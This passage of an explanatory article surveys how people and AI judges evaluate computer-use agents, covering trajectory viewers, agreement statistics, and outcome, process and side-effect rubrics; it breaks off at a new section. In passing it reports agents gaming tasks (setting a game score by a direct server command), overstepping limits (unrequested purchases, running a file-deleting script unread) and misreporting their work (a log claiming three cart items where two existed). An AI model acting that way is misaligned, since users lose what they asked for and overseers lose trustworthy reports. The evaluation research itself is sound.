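# Human feedback for computer-use agents: interfaces, kinds of judgement, and comparison with automatic rewards

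## Computer-use agents and the problem of judging their work

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating software through its graphical interface, using the screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would. Some agents work inside a web browser, and others control a whole desktop or a phone. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) lists Adept's ACT-1 of 2022 among the early models of this kind, and OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude computer use among the more recent ones. Typical tasks, mentioned in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, include filling in online forms, updating customer records and organising a calendar. Developers need to know whether an agent did what the user asked, but this is often hard to determine for such tasks.

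### The loop and its record

Most of these agents run in a loop. *Computer use is far from solved* (2026), a blog post by Steelman Labs, a company in the field, divides the loop into five stages. The program around the model captures a screenshot and usually a text version of what is on the screen. A language model reasons over this input, then writes out an action, such as clicking the "submit" button. The program executes the action and takes a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model declares the task finished or reaches its step limit.

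Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent finds the right cereal on a shop's website and puts it in the cart, but stops without placing the order. The developers use a second AI model to judge the agent's work from the record of the run, and it wrongly marks the purchase as complete.

That record is the trajectory. Lù and colleagues define it for web agents as follows. At step i the browser presents an observation oᵢ. The agent produces some written reasoning rᵢ and an action aᵢ, and the browser, which they treat as a function B, turns the old observation and the action into the next observation: oᵢ₊₁ = B(oᵢ, aᵢ). A trajectory with n observations is then the sequence

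T = (o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ₋₁, (rₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁), oₙ)

The sequence begins and ends with an observation of the screen, so it has one fewer action than observations. A step is one action together with the screens before and after it. Each observation holds a screenshot and two text descriptions of the page: the browser's own outline of the page's elements, and a simpler outline of the kind used by screen readers for blind people. Anyone who reviews the run also needs the user's instruction, g, because the sequence alone does not show what the user wanted.

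*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler definition that includes only screenshots and actions, (s₀, a₁, s₁, …, a_T, s_T). This leaves out the agent's reasoning, which is its own account of the run, but keeps the screenshots, which are evidence of what happened. If the agent in the cereal case wrote as though filling the cart completed the purchase, a reviewer who trusted its reasoning would wrongly conclude that the order had been placed. Checking the screenshots for an order confirmation would prevent this mistake.

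### What the agents can do now

Current agents succeed at most short tasks. OSWorld, a widely used benchmark, has about 360 tasks on a real desktop operating system. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeds on 83.4% of OSWorld tasks and 75.7% of the paper's own set of longer tasks. The top score on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which reproduces the OSWorld team's official results, was 90.2% in August 2026.

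*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes a successor benchmark for longer work, built by Mengqi Yuan and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong's XLANG Lab. Its 108 workflows take a person a median of about 1.6 hours and took Claude Opus 4.7 an average of 318 tool calls. According to the research group Epoch AI, an agent completes a task in full only if it passes every one of the task's checkpoints, of which there are about 27 on average; the partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints passed. At launch in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. By early December, Claude Opus 5 led Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, with 44.33% of tasks complete and a partial score of 77.67%.

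The same leaderboard has a second entry for Claude Opus 5 at the same effort setting, with scores of 31.43% and 68.31%, and does not explain the gap. Steel.dev, a site that compiles published scores, warns that entries mix different releases of the benchmark, different graders and different step budgets. Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scores 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. That is a partial score on a subset of a later version, so it is not comparable with the 44.33%. Despite these differences, the scores show that agents now get most of the way through jobs that would take a person a morning, though on the 2.0 leaderboard they still fail to finish more than half of them.

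### Why success is hard to establish

A reviewer can check a five-step run by looking at five screens. Rosset and colleagues report that filling in a form takes a handful of steps, while a workflow with several stages takes hundreds. For *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang and colleagues paid annotators, people who record judgements by following written guidelines, to label every step of long runs. One task took an annotator 5 to 20 hours.

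Most of those screens show nothing that matters, and Rosset and colleagues point out that a failure may appear in only one screenshot deep inside the run. For example, an agent may accept an extended warranty on the way to the checkout and still end on an ordinary confirmation page, so a reviewer who looks only at the end will miss the warranty. Showing everything at once makes the task harder for a reviewer that is an AI model, which then has to find one relevant image among hundreds.

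The final state can also mislead when the agent reaches it by an unintended route. Steelman Labs describes an *OSWorld 2.0* task in which the agent was supposed to play a game through its interface. Claude Opus 4.7 instead tried to set the score to 150 by sending a command directly to the game's server. In two other tasks, a hotel booking and a train ticket, models skipped the website and sent the request directly to the server. Whether that counts as success depends on what the test is for. A traveller may be content with a valid ticket however the agent got it, but a game score is worthless if nobody played for it. Epoch AI notes that the original OSWorld checks the state of the machine at the end and does not penalise unexpected or unintended actions along the way.

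About 8% of the original OSWorld's tasks are impossible by design, usually because the application lacks the feature that the instruction requires. The right response is to report this, so an agent that changes nothing on the machine may have succeeded. A reviewer often cannot tell from the recording alone whether a task is impossible. Wang and colleagues describe a menu option that seems not to exist until someone opens the right submenu.

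Even people who know all the facts can disagree about what an instruction meant. Rosset and colleagues ask whether an agent may book a table through OpenTable when the user asked for Resy, a rival booking site, and whether an answer about where the NeurIPS 2025 conference takes place may leave out its secondary venue in Mexico City. They judge by whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, giving most weight to the user's main intention. This rule allows OpenTable unless the user has ruled it out. A reasonable user would also accept $6 in place of $5.95, but not an item that nobody ordered. The rule settles many cases, but it rests on a guess about what users care about, and another team could guess differently. The cereal case is easier because the instruction to buy is clear, and the only difficulty is reading the record correctly.

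### What developers use the judgements for

The most familiar use of verdicts on agents' work is measurement. A benchmark score is a count of verdicts, so a comparison between two agents is only as reliable as those verdicts.

To debug an agent, developers want to know where and how a run went wrong, not only how many runs succeeded. Wang and colleagues observe that an agent that makes keyboard mistakes needs a different fix from one that clicks in the wrong place, and a "fail" at the end of the run does not distinguish them. It also gives the same score of zero to an agent that failed at the first subgoal and one that failed at the ninth.

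Developers also use judgements to train agents, in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, a developer collects many trajectories, discards those judged to be failures and trains a model to imitate the rest. In reinforcement learning, the developer converts each verdict into a reward, a number representing how good a trajectory or step was, and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Errors in the judgements can therefore affect an agent's behaviour as well as the evaluation statistics. For example, training on the mistaken verdict from the cereal run would teach the next agent to stop at the cart.

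### Three sources of judgement

A verdict can come from a human annotator, a checker or a judge. The annotator reads the trajectory and answers set questions about it. A checker is a program written for one task that inspects the final state or answer; for the cereal, it might look for a new order in the shop's database. A judge is an AI model that reads all or part of the trajectory and returns a verdict or a score. Lù and colleagues describe the trade-offs between them. Human review may be the most accurate but is slow and expensive. Checkers take experts a long time to write and can reject a success that their writers did not foresee, such as an offer on a different but equally valid listing for the phone the user wanted. Judges are fast and need no new program for each task, but their accuracy is uncertain. Developers also combine these methods. Programs with fixed rules produce most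 of the *OSWorld 2.0* score and, according to Snorkel AI, checks by a model supply 11.53% of it.

### Measuring how good the judgements are

To test a checker or a judge, researchers usually take human verdicts as the truth and count how often the automatic verdict departs from them. There are two ways to be wrong. A false positive is a failed run that the judge passes, like the cereal run. A false negative is a successful run that the judge fails. Take an invented example, a judge that reads 100 trajectories of which 50 succeeded:

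| | Agent succeeded | Agent failed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdict: success | 45 (true positives) | 15 (false positives) |
| Judge's verdict: failure | 5 (false negatives) | 35 (true negatives) |

Precision is the share of passed runs that actually succeeded, here 45 out of 60, or 0.75. Recall is the share of actual successes that the judge passed, 45 out of 50, or 0.90. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.82 here. If either precision or recall is very low, F1 is low even when the other is high. Some papers instead report the false positive rate, which is the share of failed runs that the judge passed, 15 out of 50, or 0.30. This differs from the share of passed runs that had actually failed, which is 15 out of 60, or 0.25.

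Which of these matters depends on the use. Suppose another judge makes ten errors of each kind on the same runs. The errors cancel out, so it passes 50 trajectories and its estimate of the agent's success rate is exactly right. But ten of those 50 are failures, so if a developer trains on them, a fifth of the training examples will be wrong. Lù and colleagues use precision as their main measure for this reason. In their tests on web agents built from 2024 and early 2025 models, the benchmarks' own checkers had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%, while a judge based on GPT-4o had 69.8% and 83.1%. The judge had the higher F1, 75.9 against 67.1, but someone choosing training data might well prefer the checkers for their precision and accept losing more good runs.

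Precision and recall require one side to be right by definition. To compare two raters on an equal footing, for instance two annotators, researchers can simply count how often they agree, but some of that agreement would arise by luck. Cohen's kappa removes it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters review 100 trajectories. Both record success on 40 and both record failure on another 40, so observed agreement is 0.8. They disagree on the remaining 20, each recording success on ten. Each rater has therefore recorded success on half of the trajectories. If they had assigned the same numbers of verdicts at random, they would on average both record success on a quarter of the trajectories and both record failure on another quarter, so chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and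 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The correction matters most when nearly all runs have the same result. If the two raters agree on 80 failures and no successes, and split the other 20 runs as before, they still agree on 80% of the runs. But each records failure 90% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa is about −0.11, slightly worse than chance. On a hard benchmark, where agents mostly fail, raters can have a high percentage of agreement without agreeing more often than they would by chance.

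Published studies report raw agreement, kappa or both. Lù and colleagues had a second annotator review one agent's runs on one of their five benchmarks, and the two annotators' raw agreement about success was 89.3%. For WebVoyager's judge, an early one based on GPT-4V, Rosset and colleagues cite 85.3% agreement with people on 300 tasks and a kappa of 0.70. In *OSWorld-Pro*, kappas between annotators and reviewers ranged from 0.847, on whether a subgoal was feasible, to 0.987, on which subgoal a step was aimed at. These kappas measure agreement on labels for single steps, many of them easy, and do not show that people would agree as well about whole runs.

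A high kappa shows that raters agree, but they can still be wrong. For example, two raters might both mistake cereal in a shopping cart for a completed purchase. Lù and colleagues had their annotators discuss disagreements until they agreed on a label, and gave them access to the websites for cases where the screenshots were not enough.

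## How interfaces show a recorded run to a reviewer

A recorded run is usually stored as a long text file and a folder of screenshots. Few people could judge an agent's work from these directly, so developers build trajectory viewers, which display the instruction, the screens and the actions, and often include a form for the verdict. The viewer's designer decides which screens a reviewer sees first, which take an extra click to reach, and whether the agent's own description of its work appears above or below the evidence. In the cereal case, where the agent filled the cart but never placed the order, these choices can determine whether the reviewer notices that the order is missing.

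### From log to turns

*Agent Trajectory Explorer* (Desmond, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a basic, general-purpose viewer from IBM Research. The viewer starts from the raw record of a run, which is one long prompt containing the instructions, the model's reasoning, its tool calls and the tools' outputs. Different agent programs arrange this material differently, so the viewer has to convert it first. The user supplies a directory of files in JSON, a structured text format, and a plug-in that translates them into the viewer's own format. If the directory holds files from several agent programs, the viewer reads a type label at the top of each file and picks the matching plug-in.

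The viewer then divides the run into turns. Each turn has a thought (what the model wrote before acting), an action (what it did) and an observation (what came back). The three parts have different visual styles, so a reader can quickly tell the agent's reasoning from a tool's reply. One turn of the cereal run might contain the thought that this is the cheapest suitable box, a click on "Add to cart" and the page that followed.

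A raw mode shows the same run as the unprocessed text that the model worked from. Desmond and colleagues intend it for people who care about the model's exact input. It can also help reviewers catch faulty conversion, because if a plug-in dropped an error message, the converted turn would show no sign that anything was missing.

The reviewer can mark any single thought or action as positive or negative. They can approve the agent's reasoning and reject the click that followed it, for example, but cannot record why. Desmond and colleagues call this kind of feedback limited and planned to let reviewers add comments and rewrite thoughts and actions. The reviewer also cannot directly mark a missing step. In the cereal run, every action up to the cart was correct, and the agent failed because it never took a necessary step. The reviewer can only put a negative mark on the final turn, where the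 agent declares the task finished.

### Matching actions to screenshots

The Explorer's layout suits agents whose observations are text. A computer-use agent's observations are mostly screenshots, and for each action the reviewer needs to see both the screen the agent based its choice on and the screen that resulted. A turn ordered as thought, action, observation shows the action beside the resulting screen, but the earlier screen is in the turn above. A viewer for computer use can instead show both screens with each action, so that every screenshot except the first and last appears twice, once as "after" and once as "before".

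If the conversion is off by one step, the display still looks plausible, but each action appears on the wrong page. A correct click on "Add to cart" might seem to land on an empty part of the cart page, and the reviewer would blame the agent.

A screenshot does not normally show where the agent clicked, so the interface has to draw a mark from the coordinates in the log. It must place the mark on the screenshot taken before the click and scale the coordinates with the image. If the screenshot is shown at half size, a click at (960, 540) belongs at (480, 270). According to *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), SPA-Bench, a benchmark for phone agents, adds red dots at tap locations and scroll indicators to the screenshots its AI judge receives. The same marks would help a human reviewer tell a click on the wrong button from a click that had no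 effect.

A screenshot taken too early can also spoil the record. If an order confirmation appears two seconds after the last screenshot, no interface can show it to the reviewer. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how people review runs in Magentic-UI, a system for supervising an agent that uses a browser. They retook screenshots by hand where the system had captured a page before it finished loading, which most teams with thousands of runs could not do.

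### Two viewers for computer use

Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, built a step viewer to study blind goal-directedness, their name for an agent's tendency to pursue a goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. In one task, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder, but the folder contains two scripts. Agents often choose one by its name without reading its contents, and running it deletes every file.

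Their viewer shows the instruction, an explanation of the task, and the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots in a single view. The annotator can move forward and backward through the steps and switch between tasks. The explanation describes the context and gives cues about what bad behaviour would look like. This helps when the danger is easy to overlook, but it also means annotators do not have to discover the problem themselves.

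Three of the paper's authors labelled 48 runs. They agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.823 on whether the agent showed the tendency and 0.829 on whether it carried out the undesired action. But the authors had designed the tasks, and the explanation panel showed them what to look for. Outside annotators without that panel might agree less. Shayegani and colleagues write that the interface lets annotators detect problems quickly and with high confidence, but they did not compare it with another interface.

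The platform that Wang, Gu and colleagues made for phone agents has three panels. The left panel shows a video made from the screenshots, with the task description, the agent's reasoning and controls for playback speed. The middle panel is a step viewer that shows the screens before and after each action. The right panel is a form with fields for whether the task was achievable, whether the agent succeeded, whether its route was optimal, side effects, repeated cycles of actions and free-text notes. An annotator can watch the whole run quickly, go to a suspicious step, and fill in the form with the evidence still in view. However, the video misses anything that appeared and vanished between two screenshots.

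In batch mode, the platform leads annotators through the collection by benchmark and agent and filters out runs they have already labelled. Nine graduate students used the platform to label 931 runs, with two to four students labelling each run. Pairs of annotators agreed on whether a run had succeeded 88.4% of the time, about as often as Lù and colleagues' annotators did for web agents. Neither team varied the interface, so these figures do not show whether the video affected agreement.

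A team can also use a general annotation tool, such as Label Studio or Potato, instead of building its own. A configuration file specifies what to display and which questions to ask, so the team can change the form without rebuilding the page. In any of these tools, pairing actions with the wrong screenshots would make the labels unreliable.

### Designs for long runs

People using a step viewer start to skip steps when a run is long. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, a 2026 study of the summaries that agents write, cites interviews in which seventeen developers said they spot-check rather than review everything.

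The simplest aid is a button that jumps to the final stage of a run. *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes an annotation interface with such a button, and four volunteer researchers used the interface to classify agents' errors. The button lets a reviewer check the end result quickly. In the cereal run, it would take them to the unpaid cart. It doesn't help them find a mistake in the middle of a run, such as the unwanted warranty.

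Other designs replace the list of steps with a graph. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) does this for the logs of coding agents. The program separates each command from the surrounding text and assigns it to a phase: finding the fault, editing the code, checking the result, or general work. Running the tests counts as finding the fault before an edit and as checking after one. The program then merges repeated actions into one node and draws arrows in the order the agent acted, so an agent that keeps returning to the same file produces a visible loop.

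Across 3,973 runs, the raw log averaged 35,664 lines and the graph about 35 nodes. Clicking a node opens the full thought, action and observation behind it. Users can also search and filter the collection. A flow diagram shows how often runs moved from one phase to another, which helps users compare successful runs with failed ones.

Jyu and colleagues tested the viewer on five people, who each had ten minutes per interface to answer five questions about a set of 25 runs. Together they gave 2 correct answers out of 25 with a command-line viewer and 21 out of 25 with the graphs. However, everyone used the command line first, so they had already practised on the same questions when they reached the graphs. The questions also suited the graphs. One was to find a run with a command repeated at least 20 times, and another was to find a thought longer than 700 characters, which is easier when the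 size of an arrowhead shows the length of a thought. Jyu and colleagues acknowledge these limits. The study supports using graphs to find patterns in a large collection, but the participants did not have to decide whether an agent had fixed the bug.

Such graphs would be harder to build for computer use. Two identical text commands usually mean much the same thing, but two clicks at the same coordinates may press "Add to cart" on one page and "Remove" on another. The program would have to identify the button each click pressed before merging the actions.

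*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a run as a tree. It is designed for research agents that read papers and run experiments unattended, for an average of 84 minutes in the study. The research goal is at the root, and each node is one turn of the agent's work. Branches show which directions the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out, with its reasons. A "walk" mode shows the same turns in order. In a tree for the cereal run, one branch might be a cheaper box that the agent rejected because it had no cartoon character, and the reviewer could check whether the box did lack one.

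Fourteen researchers each reviewed one run in Atlas and another in a standard workspace with a chat log and a document viewer. On a seven-point scale, their median rating of how well they could understand the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 with the standard workspace. Their median workload score was lower with Atlas, at 8.8 against 12.0 on a 20-point scale. The chat log contained the same pursued, deferred and ruled-out directions as Atlas's tree, but participants found them hard to locate there.

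These ratings measure how well people felt they understood a run. As Suh and colleagues say, the study does not establish that people checked the run more accurately. Three of the fourteen participants preferred the standard workspace for keeping their place.

The tree also depends on what the agent writes about itself, so a reviewer should read it as the agent's account of its choices. At one stage of each research cycle, the system prompts the agent to list two or three deferred paths unless only one path is plausible. An option the agent never considered has no branch, and some branches may exist only because of this prompt.

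### Watching a run as it happens

Some interfaces show a run while it is in progress. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) shows several agents at once as workers at desks in a pixel-art office. Each desk opens an activity feed that separates reasoning, tool requests and results. Other tabs show a timeline, a debugging log and the commands the agent ran. The user can step in with a message. Other systems let people restart a run from an earlier step to correct it, which a later section covers.

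In the evaluation, eight people answered questions about finished runs of two research tasks, training an image classifier and improving a prompt for medical questions. Each person saw one run in AgentGUI and one in the agent's standard dashboard. Half started with AgentGUI and half with the dashboard. They took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard, a 38% reduction (p = 0.023). The p-value is how often a gap at least this large would appear if the labels "AgentGUI" and "dashboard" were swapped at random within each person's results. With eight people there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to do this, and 0.023 corresponds to six of them.

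Accuracy was 93% with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, though one score of 50% pulled the dashboard's average down. The order of the interfaces was balanced, which makes the result better than the Graphectory study's in that respect. But participants were looking up facts, such as how long a stage took or which files the agent produced, and the quiz told them where to look, so it tested only part of what judging a run involves. Zhao and colleagues also caution that their group was small and rather homogeneous.

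People watching an agent live can miss some of its actions, a problem that recordings partly avoid. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had people supervise agents on websites with manipulative designs, using a split screen that showed the agent's written plan beside its actions. Eight participants described switching between the panels and often missing actions because the screen changed so fast. A reviewer of a recording can pause it, but still has to compare the text with the pictures.

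The agents in the studies of Graphectory Viewer, Atlas and AgentGUI worked mainly with text, code and files, so the studies leave much unknown about reviewing computer use. A reviewer can search text for an error message or skim it for a familiar phrase, but can search a screenshot only if the log also describes the page or the viewer extracts the words from the image. None of the three studies measured whether people can find the one screen among hundreds that shows a failure.

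### User studies of computer-use runs

The closest evidence comes from three studies of Magentic-UI by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm. The standard display shows a text log of the plan, the actions and short summaries beside the browser or its screenshots. An icon next to an action opens the matching screenshot.

In the first study, participants supervised the agent on several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. The most common error, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed. Many participants found the log long and repetitive. Five asked for highlights or annotations on the screenshots, which suggests that the screenshots alone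 did not show them where to look.

Another task was to put a pizza in an online cart, and one participant also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the log that the agent had added three items and believed it, but the cart in the browser held two.

The second study compared three ways to condense a finished run. A flowchart showed the main actions. A cited summary gave a written answer with phrases linked to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. From all three, participants could open screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted, and the full log was always available. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited summary and 65% with the specification.

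Participants also took longer with the specification, averaging 525 seconds per task against about 390 with the other two displays. Each display had its own three tasks, so the tasks may account for some of the difference. Participants' comments on their mistakes are more informative, and show that they often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes that mistake easy, since a sensible sequence of boxes can contain a step the agent executed badly.

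In the third study, the researchers combined the specification and the full log in one display, linked the two, and compared it with the standard display. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the standard one. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% with the new display and 73% with the standard one. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the standard one.

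The study had only twelve participants, so its estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the effect on accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain. Misplaced confidence rose by 0.85 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88, so the true increase could be very large or almost nothing. Still, the result is a reason not to judge an interface by how much its users like it or how sure they feel. The Atlas ratings could have the same problem.

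The tasks in the second and third studies also differ from much of what computer-use agents do. The tasks were to answer questions, and in the third study participants could open a browser and work out the answer themselves. Participants did not have to check whether an order had gone through or a setting had changed. The researchers also made the highlights and checklists by hand, and automatically generated ones might point to the wrong places.

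A better test would show different groups the same computer-use runs in different displays. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a suitable setup, built to study an interface for supervising agents. The setup replays recorded runs with the same events, agent steps and errors in both conditions, and a program checks that the text and clock times on every frame match the script. Participants in the Atlas study instead saw a different run in each interface, so differences between the runs added noise to the comparison.

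### What a display can hide or suggest

Suppose two teams build displays of the cereal run from the same log and screenshots. One team builds a summary display so that reviewers can finish in a few seconds. The other builds a step display.

| Part of the page | Summary display | Step display |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The instruction, then the agent's closing message: "I bought the cheapest matching cereal" | The instruction |
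| Requirements | Green ticks for "cartoon character", "lowest price" and "purchase made" | None |
| Screenshots | The search results and the product page | Every screen, in before-and-after pairs |
| Last action | A line of text: "Completed the purchase" | A click on "Add to cart", with a red dot on the button; the next screen shows one item in the cart and a "Place order" button |
| Agent's closing message | Already shown at the top | Below the last screenshot, with the label "written by the agent" |

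Both screenshots in the summary display are genuine, and they support two of the three ticks. A reviewer who checks the price and the cartoon character will find both correct and may well trust the third tick too. Similarly, participants in the third Magentic-UI study often checked the parts where correctness was easy to see, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. In the step display, the reviewer can see that the agent never pressed "Place order".

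The summary display has three faults, each with a parallel in real systems. One is that it leaves out the screenshot of the cart. Designers have to leave out some screenshots when a run has hundreds of screens, but a selection that favours the agent's successes will hide its failures. Wang, Gu and colleagues found that AI judges of phone runs were 2.4 to 7.0 percentage points more accurate when given up to 48 screenshots instead of only the final one. Nobody has run the same comparison with human reviewers, who might gain less because they tire. In the second Magentic-UI study, some participants did not open all the screenshots when several supported the same point.

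The summary display's line about the last action paraphrases it falsely. A model that writes such lines from the agent's reasoning can repeat the agent's mistake in more neutral wording. One Atlas user understood from a chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, then found in the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the dataset. Each line in the summary display needs at least a link to the screen that supports it, so that the reviewer can check it.

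The tick for "purchase made" comes from the agent's own claim. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' checklists worked the same way. If the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display marked it as met. They designed it this way to imitate a system that has only the log to work from, and they suspect that the green ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence. Showing an AI judge's verdict on the page could influence annotators in a similar way.

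A checklist can still be useful, because a list of actions has no entry for an action the agent never took. "Order placed" follows from the instruction, so a designer can add it to the checklist before the run starts. The display should tick it only if a screenshot shows a confirmation, and otherwise mark it as unknown. In the cereal run, the unknown mark would prompt the reviewer to look for a confirmation page and find that there isn't one.

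## Judging a whole run: success, conduct and side effects

In the cereal run, the agent chose the right box and left nothing for the shopper to undo, but it never paid for the cart. A reviewer who marks the run simply as "fail" records only the missing purchase. Some annotation schemes therefore use separate labels for the outcome, the agent's conduct and any side effects.

### What each label records

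The outcome label records whether the agent achieved the user's goal. Rosset and colleagues judge this from a reasonable user's point of view. Effort doesn't affect the label, so an agent that searched carefully for a flight but booked nothing gets the same label as an agent that never opened the browser.

The process label records how well the agent acted given what it could control, so only avoidable mistakes lower the process score. These include choosing the wrong product, miscounting, inventing a fact and giving up after one attempt. The score does not drop because of obstacles outside the agent's control, such as a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep automated programs out), a login page for which it has no password, a sold-out product or a restaurant that has closed.

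The side-effect label records changes that the user did not ask for. Lù and colleagues ask whether the agent performed unnecessary actions that "could lead to" unintended side effects, so an annotator can flag a risky action even if it did no harm. Rosset and colleagues look for side effects that matter in practice, such as adding an item to the cart or enrolling the user in a service without being asked. In one of their examples, the user asked the agent to compare delivery options for a vehicle part on two websites, and the agent also put the part in the cart.

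Side effects need their own label because a test for success can easily miss them. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) describes checkers that confirm the requested record exists but not that everything else stayed the same, so an agent that creates the record twice would pass. In the paper's tests, one agent changed data in 9 of 465 tasks that only required it to provide information. A list of success criteria has the same weakness, since nobody can write down in advance every unwanted thing an agent might do. Rosset and colleagues' AI judge therefore goes through each run once more, looking only for side effects.

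### Cases where the labels differ

The table applies Rosset and colleagues' guidelines to the cereal run and three other cases.

| Case | Outcome | Process | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent fills the cart but stops before checkout, with nothing in its way | Failure | Partial credit | None |
| A login page blocks checkout; the agent has no password and reports the problem | Failure | Full credit | None |
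| The agent buys the right laptop and an unrequested warranty | Failure | Reduced credit | Yes |
| The user names Resy; the agent books the table through OpenTable | Success, unless the user insisted on Resy | Full credit if Resy was unavailable and the agent reported the switch; reduced if it never tried Resy | None |

The agent at the login page shows why a run needs both an outcome label and a process score. Given only the outcome, a developer would treat this agent like one that got lost, and might train the next version not to behave as it did. The process score alone would lead the developer to think that the user had got the goods. The agent earns full process credit only if it reports the obstacle clearly. If it instead finds another shop and delivers what the user wanted, the outcome is a success too.

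Process and outcome labels can give the same agent very different pass rates. Rosset and colleagues ran their judge on 597 runs by a GPT-5 agent on WebTailBench, a set of web tasks. The judge passed 63.5% of the runs on process and 39.9% on outcome.

Two research teams could agree on every fact of the warranty case and still record different outcomes. Lù and colleagues flag side effects independently of success, so an annotator could record that the agent bought the laptop successfully and also caused a side effect. Rosset and colleagues assume users would not forgive an unrequested purchase and almost always count it as an outcome failure. Success rates under the two schemes are therefore not directly comparable.

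An agent's conduct can also be worse than its result. Shayegani and colleagues, studying blind goal-directedness, found that a small model, Llama-3.2-11B, intended an undesired action in 88.8% of tasks and completed it in 17.7%. They attribute the gap to the model's limited ability rather than caution. If they had recorded only completed harm, this model would have looked the safest of the nine they tested.

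The cereal run also raises a question about permission. Rosset and colleagues call the moment when an agent would commit the user to a transaction a "critical point". Stopping there counts as success if the agent lacks permission to go further, and as failure if it has permission. It can be hard to decide whether the word "buy" gives that permission. One of their tasks asked the agent to find the best men's face wash according to two magazines "then buy it on Amazon", and their rubric gave credit for taking the purchase up to the critical point but not beyond it. By that standard, an agent that took the cereal to the payment page and asked for confirmation might pass. The agent in the cereal run stopped earlier, at the cart, and told the user only that it had found the cereal. Lù and colleagues counted the run as a failure because the user had asked the agent to buy it.

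### Calculating a process score

Rosset and colleagues calculate the process score from a rubric, a list of criteria that are each worth a set number of points:

process score = points earned on applicable criteria ÷ points available on applicable criteria

The result lies between 0 and 1. Here is an invented rubric for the cereal task:

| Criterion | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
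| Find the cereals with a cartoon character on the box | 2 | 2 |
| Identify the cheapest of them | 2 | 2 |
| Put it in the cart | 2 | 2 |
| Place the order | 4 | 0 |
| If no such cereal is in stock, tell the user | 2 | Not applicable |

The agent earned 6 of the 10 applicable points, so its score is 0.6. The last criterion applies only if the shop does not have the cereal. The shop had it, so the criterion is excluded from both the numerator and the denominator. Including its two points in the denominator would lower the score to 0.5 and penalise the agent for not reporting a problem that did not exist.

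Under the same rubric, if a login page had blocked the order and the agent had reported this, it would get all four points for the order and score 1.0, even though the shopper got no cereal. If the agent had placed the order but also signed the shopper up for a paid delivery service, the scorer would add a criterion for the side effect, perhaps worth two points, and the agent would earn none of them. Its score would be 10 ÷ 12, or 0.83.

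When Rosset and colleagues need a yes-or-no process label, they count a score of 0.8 or more as success. The agent that bought an unwanted subscription would pass on process, while the agent that stopped at the cart would fail. The result also depends on the rubric's weights. If placing the order were worth one point instead of four, the agent that stopped at the cart would score 6 ÷ 7, or 0.86, and pass. Whoever writes the rubric has to decide how much placing the order should count.

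A badly written rubric can make a good run fail. One task was to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and then songs by the performers on Spotify. An early version of the judge wrote a rubric that also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs, none of which the user had requested. The run earned 5 of 9 points and failed. With a rubric limited to the request, the same run earned 5 of 6 and passed.

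When criteria depend on each other, an agent can lose points several times for one mistake. Another task asked the agent to list the members of NSYNC and Backstreet Boys and give the net worth of the one with the longest surname. The agent chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. It lost points for that choice but not on the next criterion, because it reported the net worth of the person it had chosen. The outcome was still a failure, since the user received the wrong person's net worth.

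Rosset and colleagues also found that whoever writes the rubric should not see the run first. When their judge wrote and scored the rubric in a single step, it tended to produce criteria that matched what the agent had done. They now have the judge write the rubric from the instruction alone.

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies whether agents can recover from their own earlier mistakes. It uses a similar formula to measure how much of the task an agent completed. The rubric score is the weighted share of criteria that a run satisfies, and a run succeeds only if it satisfies all of them. Unlike the process score, this formula has no exception for an agent blocked by its environment, so the agent at the login page would lose points.

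### How experts labelled AgentRewardBench

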